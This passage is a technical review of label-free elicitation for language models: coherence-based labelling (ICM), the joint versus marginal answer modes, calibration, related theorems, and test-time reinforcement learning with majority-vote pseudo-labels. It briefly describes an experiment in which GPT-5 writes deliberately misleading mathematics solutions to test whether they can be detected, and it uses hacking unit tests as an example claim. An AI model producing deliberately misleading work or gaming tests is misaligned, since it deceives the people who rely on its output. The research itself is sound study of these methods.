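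| Accuracy, with a quarter of the answers kept | First experiment | Repeat, same 100 problems | Repeat, 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24.9% | 23.3% | 30.5% |
| End | 35.6% | 44.9% | 38.1% |
| Best round of the average run | not reported | 45.7% | 39.3% |
| Average of each run's best round | 45.9% | 56.2% | 46.6% |

Choosing the best round separately for each run adds 10.5 points on the original problems and 7.3 on the new ones. The rise from 30.5% to 38.1% is the fair measure of the gain on new problems. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model on GSM8K with its own prompt. The two tests differ in detail, but sampling may be recovering ability that a better prompt would also bring out. On the training problems, the repeat ended more than nine points above the first experiment, a difference far larger than the random error in either figure.

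It isn't clear that greater coherence caused the gain. Keeping 85% of the answers in each round should come closer to true Gibbs sampling than keeping 25%, but it ended at only 27.7% in the first experiment. In the repeat, all four shares of answers that Qiu and colleagues tried keeping ended between 38% and 40% on the new problems.

More sampling can also make answers alike in unwanted ways. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. Over 2,048 rounds, the science answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, even though the science questions outnumbered the emotional ones. The model eventually described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

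This run measured style rather than correctness. Qiu and colleagues call it lightly cherry-picked, and two other set-ups gave similar but less consistent results. Still, it shows that a search for coherence can favour a shared tone when that tone makes answers easier to predict, and the search could be working as intended when this happens.

### When the most obvious pattern is the wrong one

A label-free method must infer which property of the examples the labels should track, and Wen and colleagues built a task where this was impossible. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they defined that one as better. They asked Llama 70B only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than chance. A different rule or a longer search could not have helped, because nothing in the model or the prompt indicated this preference.

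The task is harder when the model has learned the right property but another is more salient. Canavan and colleagues tested this in February 2026, along with unbalanced training data and questions that have no correct answer. They did not run ICM, and the closest method they tested was few-shot prompting with bootstrapped labels. They also tried zero-shot prompts, random labels and various probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes included CCS and one trained on easy number comparisons. None of the methods fine-tuned the language model, so the results are only indirect evidence about ICM.

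One experiment added a misleading pattern to GSM8K by giving the model one correct and one incorrect solution, with a remark that a professor had arrived at one of the two answers, chosen at random. The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two.

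When given statements from politicians and other public figures, most methods sorted them by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. The only exceptions were some combinations of probes. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in a set of online comments, most methods followed toxicity at least as closely. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception, which is mildly encouraging for methods like ICM.

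The model is the most likely cause of the errors in these cases, since zero-shot prompting, which does not use agreement between answers, also made the political mistake. But coherence offers little protection against such errors, because labels that follow political leaning can predict one another as well as labels that follow the truth.

Unbalanced training data hurt the label-free methods when the models had to pick out malicious computer commands. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious example as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75. Because it never used the unbalanced data, the probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with Llama 70B, but it reached only 0.67 with Llama 8B.

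An imbalance between right and wrong solutions in the training set did not always hurt performance. On GSM8K, CCS and a related probing method worked at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, but much worse when every solution was right.

Canavan and colleagues tested how methods handle questions without a correct answer by mixing mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A method that recognised the difference would give the mathematics very high or very low scores and the politics scores in between. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics, which is 50% when both kinds of claim have identical scores and approaches 100% in the ideal case. Every label-free method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked correct mathematics above incorrect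 mathematics more than 80% of the time, so high confidence didn't show that a question had a correct answer.

The more favourable results above come from experiments that mostly avoided these difficulties. Shrivastava and colleagues note that their tests used roughly balanced data, objective answers and no pattern more salient than the truth.

### The missing comparison between the two rules

No published study appears to have checked both the joint mode and the marginal modes of one language model's distribution over a batch of separate questions against an answer key. We therefore don't know how much accuracy label-free elicitation loses by choosing the joint mode over the marginal modes.

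Gadetsky and colleagues made the closest comparison, between labels chosen for their joint probability and the same model's zero-shot answers. Their fine-tuning method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 23 points across 13 language tasks, and on six of them it matched fine-tuning with correct labels. Accuracy increased with the number of questions the model scored together. Their prompting method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K by 39 points, although that method isn't designed to find the most jointly probable set of labels.

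These gains can't come from the rule alone. If the zero-shot answers were the marginal modes and the model's probabilities were right, switching to the joint mode could not have raised average accuracy. So the zero-shot probabilities must have been wrong, or different from the marginals of the joint distribution. The comparison mostly measures how much it helps a model to see other questions and answers. To measure the effect of the rule, the model would need to see them when producing both sets of labels.

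One of Qiu and colleagues' experiments compares joint and separate probabilities from the same model, but uses them to judge answers rather than choose them. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and a far smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored them. Qwen3-0.6B gave the misleading solutions higher probabilities when it scored each solution separately. But the honest solutions gained more probability when scored alongside the others in their group, and this gain distinguished honest from misleading solutions much better than the separate probabilities did.

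The gain is the joint log-probability minus the sum of the separate ones, so it differs from coherence. Ranking the solutions by coherence would add the separate log-probabilities back in, and those favoured the misleading solutions. It is also not yet known whether the signal works on deception that a model produces without being asked to.

Earlier comparisons of the two rules don't establish which works better for label-free elicitation. In Tomov and colleagues' tests, all the items belonged to the answer to a single question, and Dembczyński and colleagues studied multi-label classifiers, not language models.

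## Why can coherent answers beat independent ones?

On TruthfulQA, training on ICM's labels gave about 91% accuracy, while zero-shot answers were right about 60% of the time. An ideal Bayesian model's own probabilities would not predict such a gap. The model would have a single joint distribution over all the answers and make every prediction by conditioning that distribution on the prompt. Given one question and no examples, it would return that question's marginal probabilities, so its zero-shot answers would be the marginal modes. No other set of answers would then have higher expected accuracy under the joint distribution.

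This argument must fail somewhere for real models. Their zero-shot probabilities may be poor estimates of the marginals, or the search may use logical constraints that the model doesn't apply by itself. A more ambitious explanation is that the truth is one of several coherent viewpoints a model can adopt, and that the model's probabilities reflect how common a viewpoint is rather than how likely it is to be true.

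### Zero-shot answers as estimates of the marginals

ICM's prompts end with "I think this Claim is", and the model has to continue with "True" or "False". Wen and colleagues say that without examples, the model lacks the context to understand the task. Prompts with random labels support this explanation because they succeed even though the labels contain no information about which claims are true.

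The stray space in ICM's prompts is another reason for doubt. When Shrivastava and colleagues added a space after "The capital of France is", the model's continuation changed from "Paris" to "1300KM from Spain".

Even an ideal model might learn something from seeing the other questions. For example, an unlabelled list of solutions to arithmetic problems makes it clearer that "True" means "mathematically correct". When the questions are answered jointly, the marginal for question i is p(yᵢ | x₁, …, xₙ), while a zero-shot prompt gives only p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

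Falck and colleagues take the drift they found over long runs of made-up examples to mean that a model's predictions are ambiguous. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) take a milder view of a related problem, the effect of example order. They measure how much it adds to log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. Suppose one order gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. The average loss is 0.58 bits, but the averaged prediction of 0.7 has a loss of only 0.51 bits. So a developer can get better marginals by varying the examples and their order and averaging the predictions, without looking for the joint mode.

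Some evidence suggests that the zero-shot probabilities are fairly well calibrated, meaning that, for instance, answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. Nearly all the base models, including the very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. On mathematics problems, they became poorly calibrated when they reasoned before answering.

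Calibration doesn't make answers useful, though. A model that gives both options 50% on every true-or-false question, and is right half the time, is perfectly calibrated. Those tests also had models answer questions, whereas ICM's tasks have them judge an answer someone else proposed.

The calibration of chat models is harder to generalise about. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and chat versions of six models and found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased calibration error by 13.1%. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), the chat version was worse calibrated in five of eight pairs and better in three. In one of those three, calibration error fell from 0.220 to 0.085.

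If poor zero-shot estimates fully explained why coherent labelling does better, its advantage would come entirely from better prompts and not from using the joint mode. Marginal modes estimated from equally good prompts should then do at least as well.

### What logical constraints add

In Alpaca, every pair of responses produces two claims, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Suppose a model gives the first claim a 0.8 probability of being true and the second 0.7. Judged separately, both are labeled true, so exactly one of the two labels is right. A model that labels both claims true for every pair will be right 50% of the time, however well it can tell good responses from bad ones.

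If we now require exactly one claim in each pair to be true and choose the one with the higher probability, the labels are right whenever the model ranks the two responses correctly. If it does so for 70% of pairs, accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, even though the model has no new information. This may partly explain why zero-shot accuracy on Alpaca was only about 50%.

An ideal model would gain nothing from the constraint, because its two probabilities would already add up to 1. A real model can gain a lot, but not from choosing the joint mode over the marginal modes. The constraint reduces the two claims to a single yes-or-no question, on which the joint mode and the marginal modes must agree.

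Much the same is true of the mathematics problems, where at most one numerical answer can be correct. If a model's probabilities satisfied that constraint, at most one number could have a probability above 50%. The marginal modes would mark solutions with that number true and all others false, or mark every solution false if no number exceeded 50%. Shrivastava and colleagues applied this same rule to zero-shot answers, and fine-tuning on the resulting labels almost matched fine-tuning on correct ones. One of the strongest results for "consistent" labels is therefore also a good result for marginal modes, provided the constraint is applied before the modes are taken.

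Constraints rarely settle the labels by themselves. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. There are 16 ways to label them, and four remain if exactly one claim in each opposing pair must be true. Two of these are mixed, with either honesty and hacking tests or lying and correct code labeled as more harmless. Given the model's idea of harmlessness, the labels in these mixed sets are hard to predict from one another, which leaves a fully sensible set and its exact opposite. To choose the sensible set, the model must also consider it more probable than the opposite.

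The two research groups disagree about which part of the method matters most. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability, because ICM's best results were often just as good without the logical consistency constraints. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose simpler methods didn't aim for mutual predictability, consider bootstrapping and logical consistency the most useful parts. Both groups can be right if the constraints mainly prevent runs from giving every example the same label.

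On TruthfulQA, the constraints came from the answer key, so some of the improvement there was outside help.

### The truth as one viewpoint among several

Suppose a model has learned three viewpoints on three claims. The first viewpoint holds that all three claims are true (TTT) and has a weight of 0.4 in the model's joint distribution. The second holds that only the third claim is true (FFT), and the third holds that only the second claim is true (FTF). The second and third viewpoints have a weight of 0.3 each.

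The most likely combination of answers to the three claims, the joint mode, is true, true, true (TTT). Taken separately, the first claim is false with probability 0.6, and the other two are each true with probability 0.7. Choosing the most likely answer to each claim therefore gives FTT, a combination of views that nobody holds.

| If the truth is | Model's weight | Accuracy of TTT (joint mode) | Accuracy of FTT (marginal modes) |
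|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0.4 | 100% | 66.7% |
| FFT | 0.3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| FTF | 0.3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Average, using the weights | | 60% | 66.7% |

The marginal modes get two claims right whichever viewpoint is true, while the joint mode bets on one viewpoint. That would be a bad bet if the truth were drawn at random from the three viewpoints, with the model's weights as the odds. But the truth about a set of claims is fixed. If it is TTT, the joint mode gets every claim right, and the marginal modes get the first claim wrong because the two false viewpoints happen to agree on it.

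Over many topics, choosing the joint mode improves accuracy only if the leading viewpoint is true often enough. If it is true on a share q of them, the joint mode's average accuracy is q + (1 − q)/3, which exceeds 66.7% only when q is above one half. The model gave TTT a weight of at most one half, since otherwise the two choices would have agreed. The joint mode is therefore more accurate on average only if the leading viewpoint is true more often than its weight implies.

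That could happen because a base model learns to predict what people write. If 40% of writers named Canberra as the capital of Australia, 30% Sydney and 30% Melbourne, a model that reproduced those frequencies would give Canberra a probability of 0.4, although Canberra is certainly right. People can be wrong in many different ways, which splits the probability among the wrong answers. But some false beliefs are more popular than the truth, and on those topics the joint mode would do worse than its probability implies.

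Qiu and colleagues describe pretraining data in similar terms. They argue that a small number of "personas" explain much of the variation in what people say online, and that a model tends to answer each question as the persona best represented in that context. As a result, its answers to different questions can contradict each other. Rewarding coherence across questions pushes the model towards answers that one persona could give. In their experiment with science and emotional questions, Gibbs sampling did move towards a single style, but it was the emotional style, which was in the minority. This suggests that it is easier to get a model to settle on one viewpoint than to make sure that viewpoint is the right one.

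The calibration results count somewhat against this explanation. Per-question accuracy depends only on individual answers, so the joint mode can't be more accurate than independent answers unless some answers are right more often than their probabilities suggest. In the example, the first claim would have to be true more than half the time, although the model gives it a probability of 0.4. Base models that answer directly don't seem to be that far off on ordinary questions. Still, calibration is an average over all the answers with a given probability, so a calibration test wouldn't show whether the answers in the most coherent set are right more often than others with the same probability, and they could be.

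### What the worst-case theorem proves

Qiu and colleagues have a theorem (their Theorem 5.5) in favour of coherence. It concerns a developer who has correct labels for N randomly chosen questions and must pick an answer to every question. Choosing the answer set that fits the labels best isn't enough, because a huge number of sets fit them perfectly and differ everywhere else. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty from each set's accuracy on the labelled questions:

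penalty for y = √[(2 × description length of y + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N)]

The description length of an answer set y is −log₂ p(y), the number of bits an efficient code needs to record it. This is coherence with the sign reversed. Few sets have short descriptions, so one that does is unlikely to fit the labels by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer set's true accuracy is within a penalty of its accuracy on the labelled questions, and the penalty grows with description length. With a thousand labels and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 15 percentage points for a set that takes 20 bits to describe and 45 points for one that takes 200.

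The theorem is about which probability distribution P should supply the description lengths. Let Q be any distribution over answer sets, and write L for log₂(1/δ). When δ is very small, the chosen set's accuracy is, with probability 1 − δ, at least about:

average accuracy of sets drawn from Q − √(2L/N) − √(2/(NL)) × (H + KL)

H is the entropy of Q, the fewest bits needed on average to describe a set drawn from it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed when the code is based on P. (The published formula adds H where the proof requires subtracting it, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) If Q is the distribution that generates the correct answers, the guarantee is strongest when P is as close as possible to Q, because only KL depends on P. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation to Q anyone can get.

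This result concerns which distribution to use in the penalty. It doesn't compare the joint mode with the marginal modes, and it can't refute the argument for the marginal modes, because Qiu and colleagues measure accuracy per question.

The three viewpoints show how far the guarantee can be from actual accuracy. If Q is the model's own distribution and the model is right about the odds, the first term is the average agreement between two random draws from it. This average is 56%, lower than the accuracy of either TTT or FTT, and the other two terms reduce the guarantee further. FTT always gets two of the three claims right, so putting all of Q on it would raise the first term to 66.7%. But P gives FTT a probability of zero, so the KL penalty would be infinite, which rules FTT out.

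The condition on δ is also demanding, since L has to be much larger than the description length. Suppose the sets take 100 bits to describe on average and L is 1,000, so the guarantee may fail with probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With 200,000 labels, the second term weakens the guarantee by 10 points and the third by 1. So even in the setting where the theorem holds, a better choice of P can improve the guarantee by no more than a point.

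Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can take a valid lower bound, subtract something from it, and call a method optimal for the result. A method that is best in the worst case can also do worse than others in typical cases. They haven't compared coherence with other penalties using the same amount of computing power, and they call that comparison the most important next step.

Label-free elicitation has no labelled questions at all, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Qiu and colleagues argue that the labels are hidden in the pretraining data. For an ideal Bayesian model, if A is a set of new answers and B is the pretraining data, the definition of conditional probability gives:

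log p(A | B) + log p(B) = log p(A) + log p(B | A)

The pretraining data B is fixed, so log p(B) doesn't depend on which answers the model chooses. Choosing the most probable answers given B is therefore the same as choosing answers that are simple in themselves and would also have helped to predict B. This leads to the conjecture that maximising coherence alone is equivalent to the penalised rule, as long as the number of unlabelled questions is about right. The supporting argument is informal and isn't presented as a proof.

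One experiment tested which models judge coherence well. Base, chat and reasoning versions of Qwen3 scored eight chatbots' answers to open-ended research questions, and these scores were compared with the chatbots' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two replies. As the Qwen3 models got larger, the trend in agreement was most favourable for base models and least favourable for chat models. This fits the theorem, which supports staying close to the data, but eight chatbots is a very small sample, and LMArena measures which replies people prefer, which aren't always the true ones.

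### Coherent but false

One objection to coherent labelling is that it could settle on answers that support one another but are all wrong, like the claims in a consistent conspiracy theory.

Qiu and colleagues reply that the search starts from a pretrained model. Because the model was trained on a great deal of text about the world, a theory that contradicts that text begins with a low probability. They expect stronger reasoning models to detect contradictions that weaker ones miss. They also argue that a false mathematical argument must avoid the true statements that would expose it, so it fits badly with answers to related questions. Their strongest claim, which they don't prove, is that being plausible across many related contexts "is equivalent to actually being truthful". They concede that pretraining may not be enough to single out one best answer set.

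They also require that the true answer set have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the model, although the truth needn't be the most probable answer to every question. In the example with three viewpoints, the average description takes 1.57 bits. TTT meets the condition at 1.32 bits, while FFT and FTF fail it at 1.74.

The truth has to pass this test to be the joint mode, because the most probable set can't have a longer description than average. But passing doesn't guarantee that the truth is the joint mode. Suppose a false account has a probability of 0.4, the truth has 0.35, and five other accounts have 0.05 each. The truth passes because its description takes 1.51 bits, compared with an average of 2.14. The false account is still the joint mode, and raising β makes the search more likely to choose it.

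This is most likely to happen with popular mistakes. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to bring out superhuman knowledge, partly because some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong. Canavan and colleagues found that labels can follow political leaning when the prompt asks about facts, and a party line is also a coherent viewpoint. People may well want labels most for questions far from anything in the pretraining data, but these carry a different risk. Qiu and colleagues note that the harm to accuracy on such questions can be arbitrarily large, because the model has little basis for favoring the truth.

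Qiu and colleagues also argue from history that ideologies now recognised as wrong, such as the defence of slavery, almost always collapsed because they conflicted with new observations or ideas, such as universal human rights. This is a good argument for seeking coherence while learning new things. But a search over a fixed batch of questions with a fixed model gets no new observations, so nothing in it would contradict a false viewpoint that is consistent with all of the model's training data.

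### A guarantee for answers that shouldn't depend on wording

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) prove in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* that a kind of coherence always helps under certain conditions. They use the word differently, to mean that a model gives the same probabilities for inputs with the same meaning, such as a question and its paraphrase.

Their method replaces the original model with the coherent model closest to it, a step known as projection. They measure closeness with a Bregman divergence, a family of distance-like measures that includes squared distance and KL divergence. If π₀ is the original model, π̂ is its projection and π* is the true distribution of answers, they prove that:

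distance from π* to π̂ ≤ distance from π* to π₀ − distance from π̂ to π₀

The new model is therefore closer to the truth by at least the distance it moved. This is a version of Pythagoras' theorem, and it requires the true distribution to be coherent. That is a safe assumption for paraphrases, because the right answer to a question doesn't depend on its wording.

With KL divergence, getting closer to the truth means lowering log-loss, which doesn't necessarily produce more correct answers. Suppose a model gives a claim a 0.9 probability of being true in one wording and 0.4 in another, and both wordings are equally common. The projection gives it 0.71 in both.

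| | Log-loss before | Log-loss after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.74 bits | 0.49 bits | 50% | 100% |
| The claim is false | 2.03 bits | 1.79 bits | 50% | 0% |

The loss falls by 0.24 bits in both cases. But if the claim is false, the model goes from being right about one wording to being wrong about both. The guarantee still holds because the loss heavily penalised the model's confident mistake, and the projection makes that mistake less confident.

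Mohri and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for cases where the truth is only nearly coherent. When the loss function is suitably smooth, the projection still helps if the truth's distance from the nearest coherent model is a small enough fraction of the distance the projection moves. With their constants, that fraction is about 1 in 40,000 for log-loss with no probability below 1%. The guarantee therefore allows only small differences between the true answers to questions that look equivalent.

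The main guarantee extends beyond paraphrases to any convex set of models that contains the truth. A set is convex if any mixture of two models in the set is also in the set. One example is the set of models whose probabilities for "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" add up to 1. The guarantee therefore supports using logical constraints to correct a model's marginal probabilities before choosing answers.

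The projection argument doesn't support picking a single viewpoint, because it requires a convex set and the three viewpoints don't form one. For example, a half-and-half mixture of TTT and FFT isn't a viewpoint. The smallest convex set that contains the three viewpoints also contains every mixture of them. That includes the model's own marginals, so projecting them onto this set would change nothing.

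## What happens when the chosen answers become training data?

Training a model on its chosen answers changes the probabilities that determine its next choice. If the developer keeps repeating this, an answer that began with a small lead can become the only one the model gives. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) applies the per-question rule in this kind of loop. Most of the experiments below use small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

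### A vote used as a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train a model on the questions of a test without showing it the answers:

1. Sample 64 responses to a question and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most common answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 otherwise.
4. Use 32 of the responses to update the model so that rewarded responses become more likely, then return to step 1.

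Steps 1 and 2 are self-consistency. Step 4 uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for the same question.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the accuracy of a single response rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, TTRL did almost as well as training on the same problems with the correct answers.

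A model can also become more accurate than its initial majority votes. On a third mathematics test, AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did so by more than 20 points. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the training loop, in which a better model produces better labels.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with the labels. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 alone and then tested it on MATH-500. It scored 65.5%, up from 32.7% before training, while training on MATH-500 itself raised the score to 73.0%. Training on 30 AIME problems therefore produced about four-fifths of the gain from training on MATH-500, even though a vote over 16 responses without training gets only 19.2% of those AIME problems right. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, this model's average response to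 the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The model may have learned to finish its answers within the 3,072-token limit as much as to get them right.

### How a lead becomes a certainty

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the loop does to a single question. TTRL rewards agreement with the majority but penalizes large changes to the model. The best response to that combination is to multiply the probability of every chain of reasoning that ends in the majority answer by the same factor K, then rescale. If the majority answer had a share p, its new share is:

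K × p / (K × p + 1 − p)

A real update moves in the same direction, but only part of the way. If the majority answer never changes and every update increases its share, then that share converges to 1, as He and colleagues prove. In the limit, the reasoning chains that lead to the majority answer keep their original proportions relative to one another, and the probability of every other chain goes to 0.

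In the earlier example with eleven chains, answer B had 45%, C had 35% and A had 20%. With K = 2, B's share rises to 62%, 77% and then 87% over three full updates. The accuracy of a single response therefore rises from 45% to 87% if B is correct, but falls from 35% to 8% if C is correct.

On this account, a trained model should end up giving the answers that won its first votes, which would make it only as accurate as those votes. Zuo and colleagues' models became more accurate than that, so the majority answer must have changed on many questions. The theorem applies to each question separately, but in a real run, training on one question also affects the answers to others.

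He et al. tested both effects with a reward for confident responses, which sharpens a model much as a vote does. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only made the model's most likely answer more likely. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. They then trained on six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, again one at a time, and tested the model on two different problems. The model got both wrong before training and both right afterwards. Training on a wrong answer can therefore improve answers to other problems, although two test problems are very few.

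### Errors that more samples can't fix

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a label can be wrong. Either the model's most probable answer is wrong, or the vote among sampled answers may by chance select a different one.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a single response is right with probability ρ. Let B be 1 if the more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that a vote over m responses differs from the more probable answer. Then:

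probability of a wrong label = B + (1 − 2B) × V

V ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

If ρ is 0.6, the more probable answer is right, and a vote over 65 responses is wrong about 5% of the time (the bound is 27%). With 301 responses, the bound falls to 0.2%. If ρ is 0.4, a single response is wrong 60% of the time, and a vote over 65 is wrong about 95% of the time. The vote then gives a correct label only when sampling noise makes the less probable answer win, which happens less often as the number of responses grows.

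Wang and colleagues show that their bound on the trained model's error includes the share of questions on which the model's more probable answer is wrong, and that adding training examples doesn't reduce this term. These questions can't be identified from the votes, because a confident mistake looks the same as a confident correct answer.

The clearest example is a run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025. Almost all the labels were wrong throughout, yet the average share of responses that agreed with the majority rose towards 100% while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. Because accuracy started so low, the run is better evidence that agreement can grow without correctness than that TTRL does great damage.

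The same model lost much more accuracy on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, falling from 39.5% to 10.9% with TTRL. Wang and colleagues tried TTRL on 30 combinations of model and test. Accuracy rose in 23 and fell in four, and the other three runs collapsed. These figures come from the end of each run, not its best point.

Long runs on large training sets are riskier. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 problems. At first, majority labels worked at least as well as correct ones. Later, the model's answers to the same problem agreed more and more often while its accuracy fell. Even with settings tuned for stability, the run collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Small training sets were safer, which suits TTRL's original use on a single test. Shrivastava and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they fine-tuned on about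 30,000 self-labelled examples.

### Mostly correct rewards from mostly wrong labels

TTRL can work even when most of its labels are wrong. At the start of Zuo and colleagues' run on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When the label is wrong, a wrong answer that differs from it still correctly gets a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". This happened often because the model's wrong answers were scattered, and its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its responses.

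*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which rewarding the most common answer produces mostly incorrect rewards. Out of 32 responses, 18 give the same wrong answer, 10 give the right one, and 4 give other wrong answers. The vote rewards the 18 and gives the rest nothing, which is the correct reward only for the 4 other wrong answers. If instead 5 responses shared a wrong answer, 2 were right and 25 gave various other wrong answers, those 25 would correctly get nothing, so 25 of the 32 rewards would be correct.

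In both cases, every positive reward still goes to a wrong response, so reward accuracy makes the scattered case look better than it is. Shen and colleagues audited a TTRL run on MATH-500 and found that reward accuracy began and ended at about 94%. In the last part of the run, 82% of the remaining errors were rewards for wrong responses.

GRPO also reinforces each rewarded response more strongly when fewer responses are rewarded. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) show that if a fraction f of the responses get a reward of 1, each of those has a weight of √((1 − f)/f). The weight is 2.3 when 5 of 32 responses agree, compared with 0.9 when 18 do. Yan and colleagues see this as a way for weak, unreliable majorities to take over. However, the total weight on rewarded responses, divided by 32, is smaller for the weak majority (0.36 against 0.50) because fewer responses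 are rewarded.

### Correct answers that die out

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through TTRL training. They classed 44.5% as right throughout and only 0.7% as newly learned, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. The share of problems on which accuracy fell depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, it was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

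For the Llama model, Lin and colleagues looked at the MATH-500 problems that had got worse or stayed wrong by the end of training. The correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never in the last third. Some decline was guaranteed because they chose the problems by how they ended, but they also report that problems rarely recovered after getting worse.

The Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% after TTRL. If accuracy had fallen to zero on the 53.8% of problems counted as "degraded", the total could not have exceeded 46.2%. Assuming the 52.1% and 53.8% figures describe the same point in training, the model must still have answered some of the degraded problems correctly part of the time, so the 53.8% figure doesn't mean that over half the problems went from right to wrong.

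Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, as a warning sign that needs no answer key. It rises while several answers are still common and falls as one becomes dominant, before accuracy visibly drops. But it also falls when the model settles on a correct answer, so a low flip rate doesn't show whether the model has settled on right or wrong answers.

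Wrong majorities are more common on harder tests. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, a vote over 16 responses from the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model was wrong on 35% of MATH-500, 51% of AMC and 81% of AIME 2024. When Zuo and colleagues trained that model on each MATH-500 difficulty level separately, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

### Outside checks and selective labels

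Liao and colleagues add evidence from outside the vote. A second language model turns each response into a short Python program, and a response whose answer matches the program's output gets extra votes, typically five instead of one. In the example with 18 wrong and 10 right responses, suppose five of the right ones matched their programs' output and none of the wrong ones did. The right answer would then win by 30 votes to 18.

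Giving extra votes to answers that passed a check beat plain TTRL in all 15 comparisons. It also worked better than using the check as a strict filter. The check was only about 73% accurate with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On logic puzzles, where a solver can test an answer directly, plain TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while the version with checks raised it to 78.5%.

Without using outside evidence, Yan and colleagues reward the majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the responses and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 points. They also penalize answers that are both rare and reached with high uncertainty. This rule would not reward an answer given by 5 of 32 responses, but it would still reward the one given by 18, which has 56% of the vote and a 25-point lead.

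Lin and colleagues reduce the reward while a problem's majority answer is unstable, give a small reward to minority answers with many votes, and skip some updates once a contested answer has become dominant. Shen and colleagues train a separate checker on a limited set of questions with known correct answers. If the checker rejects the most common answer, it considers the second most common. If it rejects both, no response gets a reward. This method could lead to the 10 correct responses being rewarded, but it requires some labeled data.

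| Remedy | Model and test | TTRL | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python checks (Liao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Strong majorities only (Yan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 16.8% | 26.9% |
| Monitoring flips (Lin and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 15.6% | 24.1% |
| Checker trained on labels (Shen and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 20.2% | 24.8% |

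The table shows some of the larger gains, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Most gains on easier tests were smaller. On MATH-500, for instance, Python checks raised the first model's score from 73.0% to 74.6%. Selective labels lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score on another test, Minerva, from 31.6% to 29.5%.

### Scattered errors and errors that follow a rule

TTRL repeatedly chooses an answer to each question separately and trains the model using those answers as labels. Whether jointly chosen answers would make better training data depends partly on which questions have wrong labels, as well as how many.

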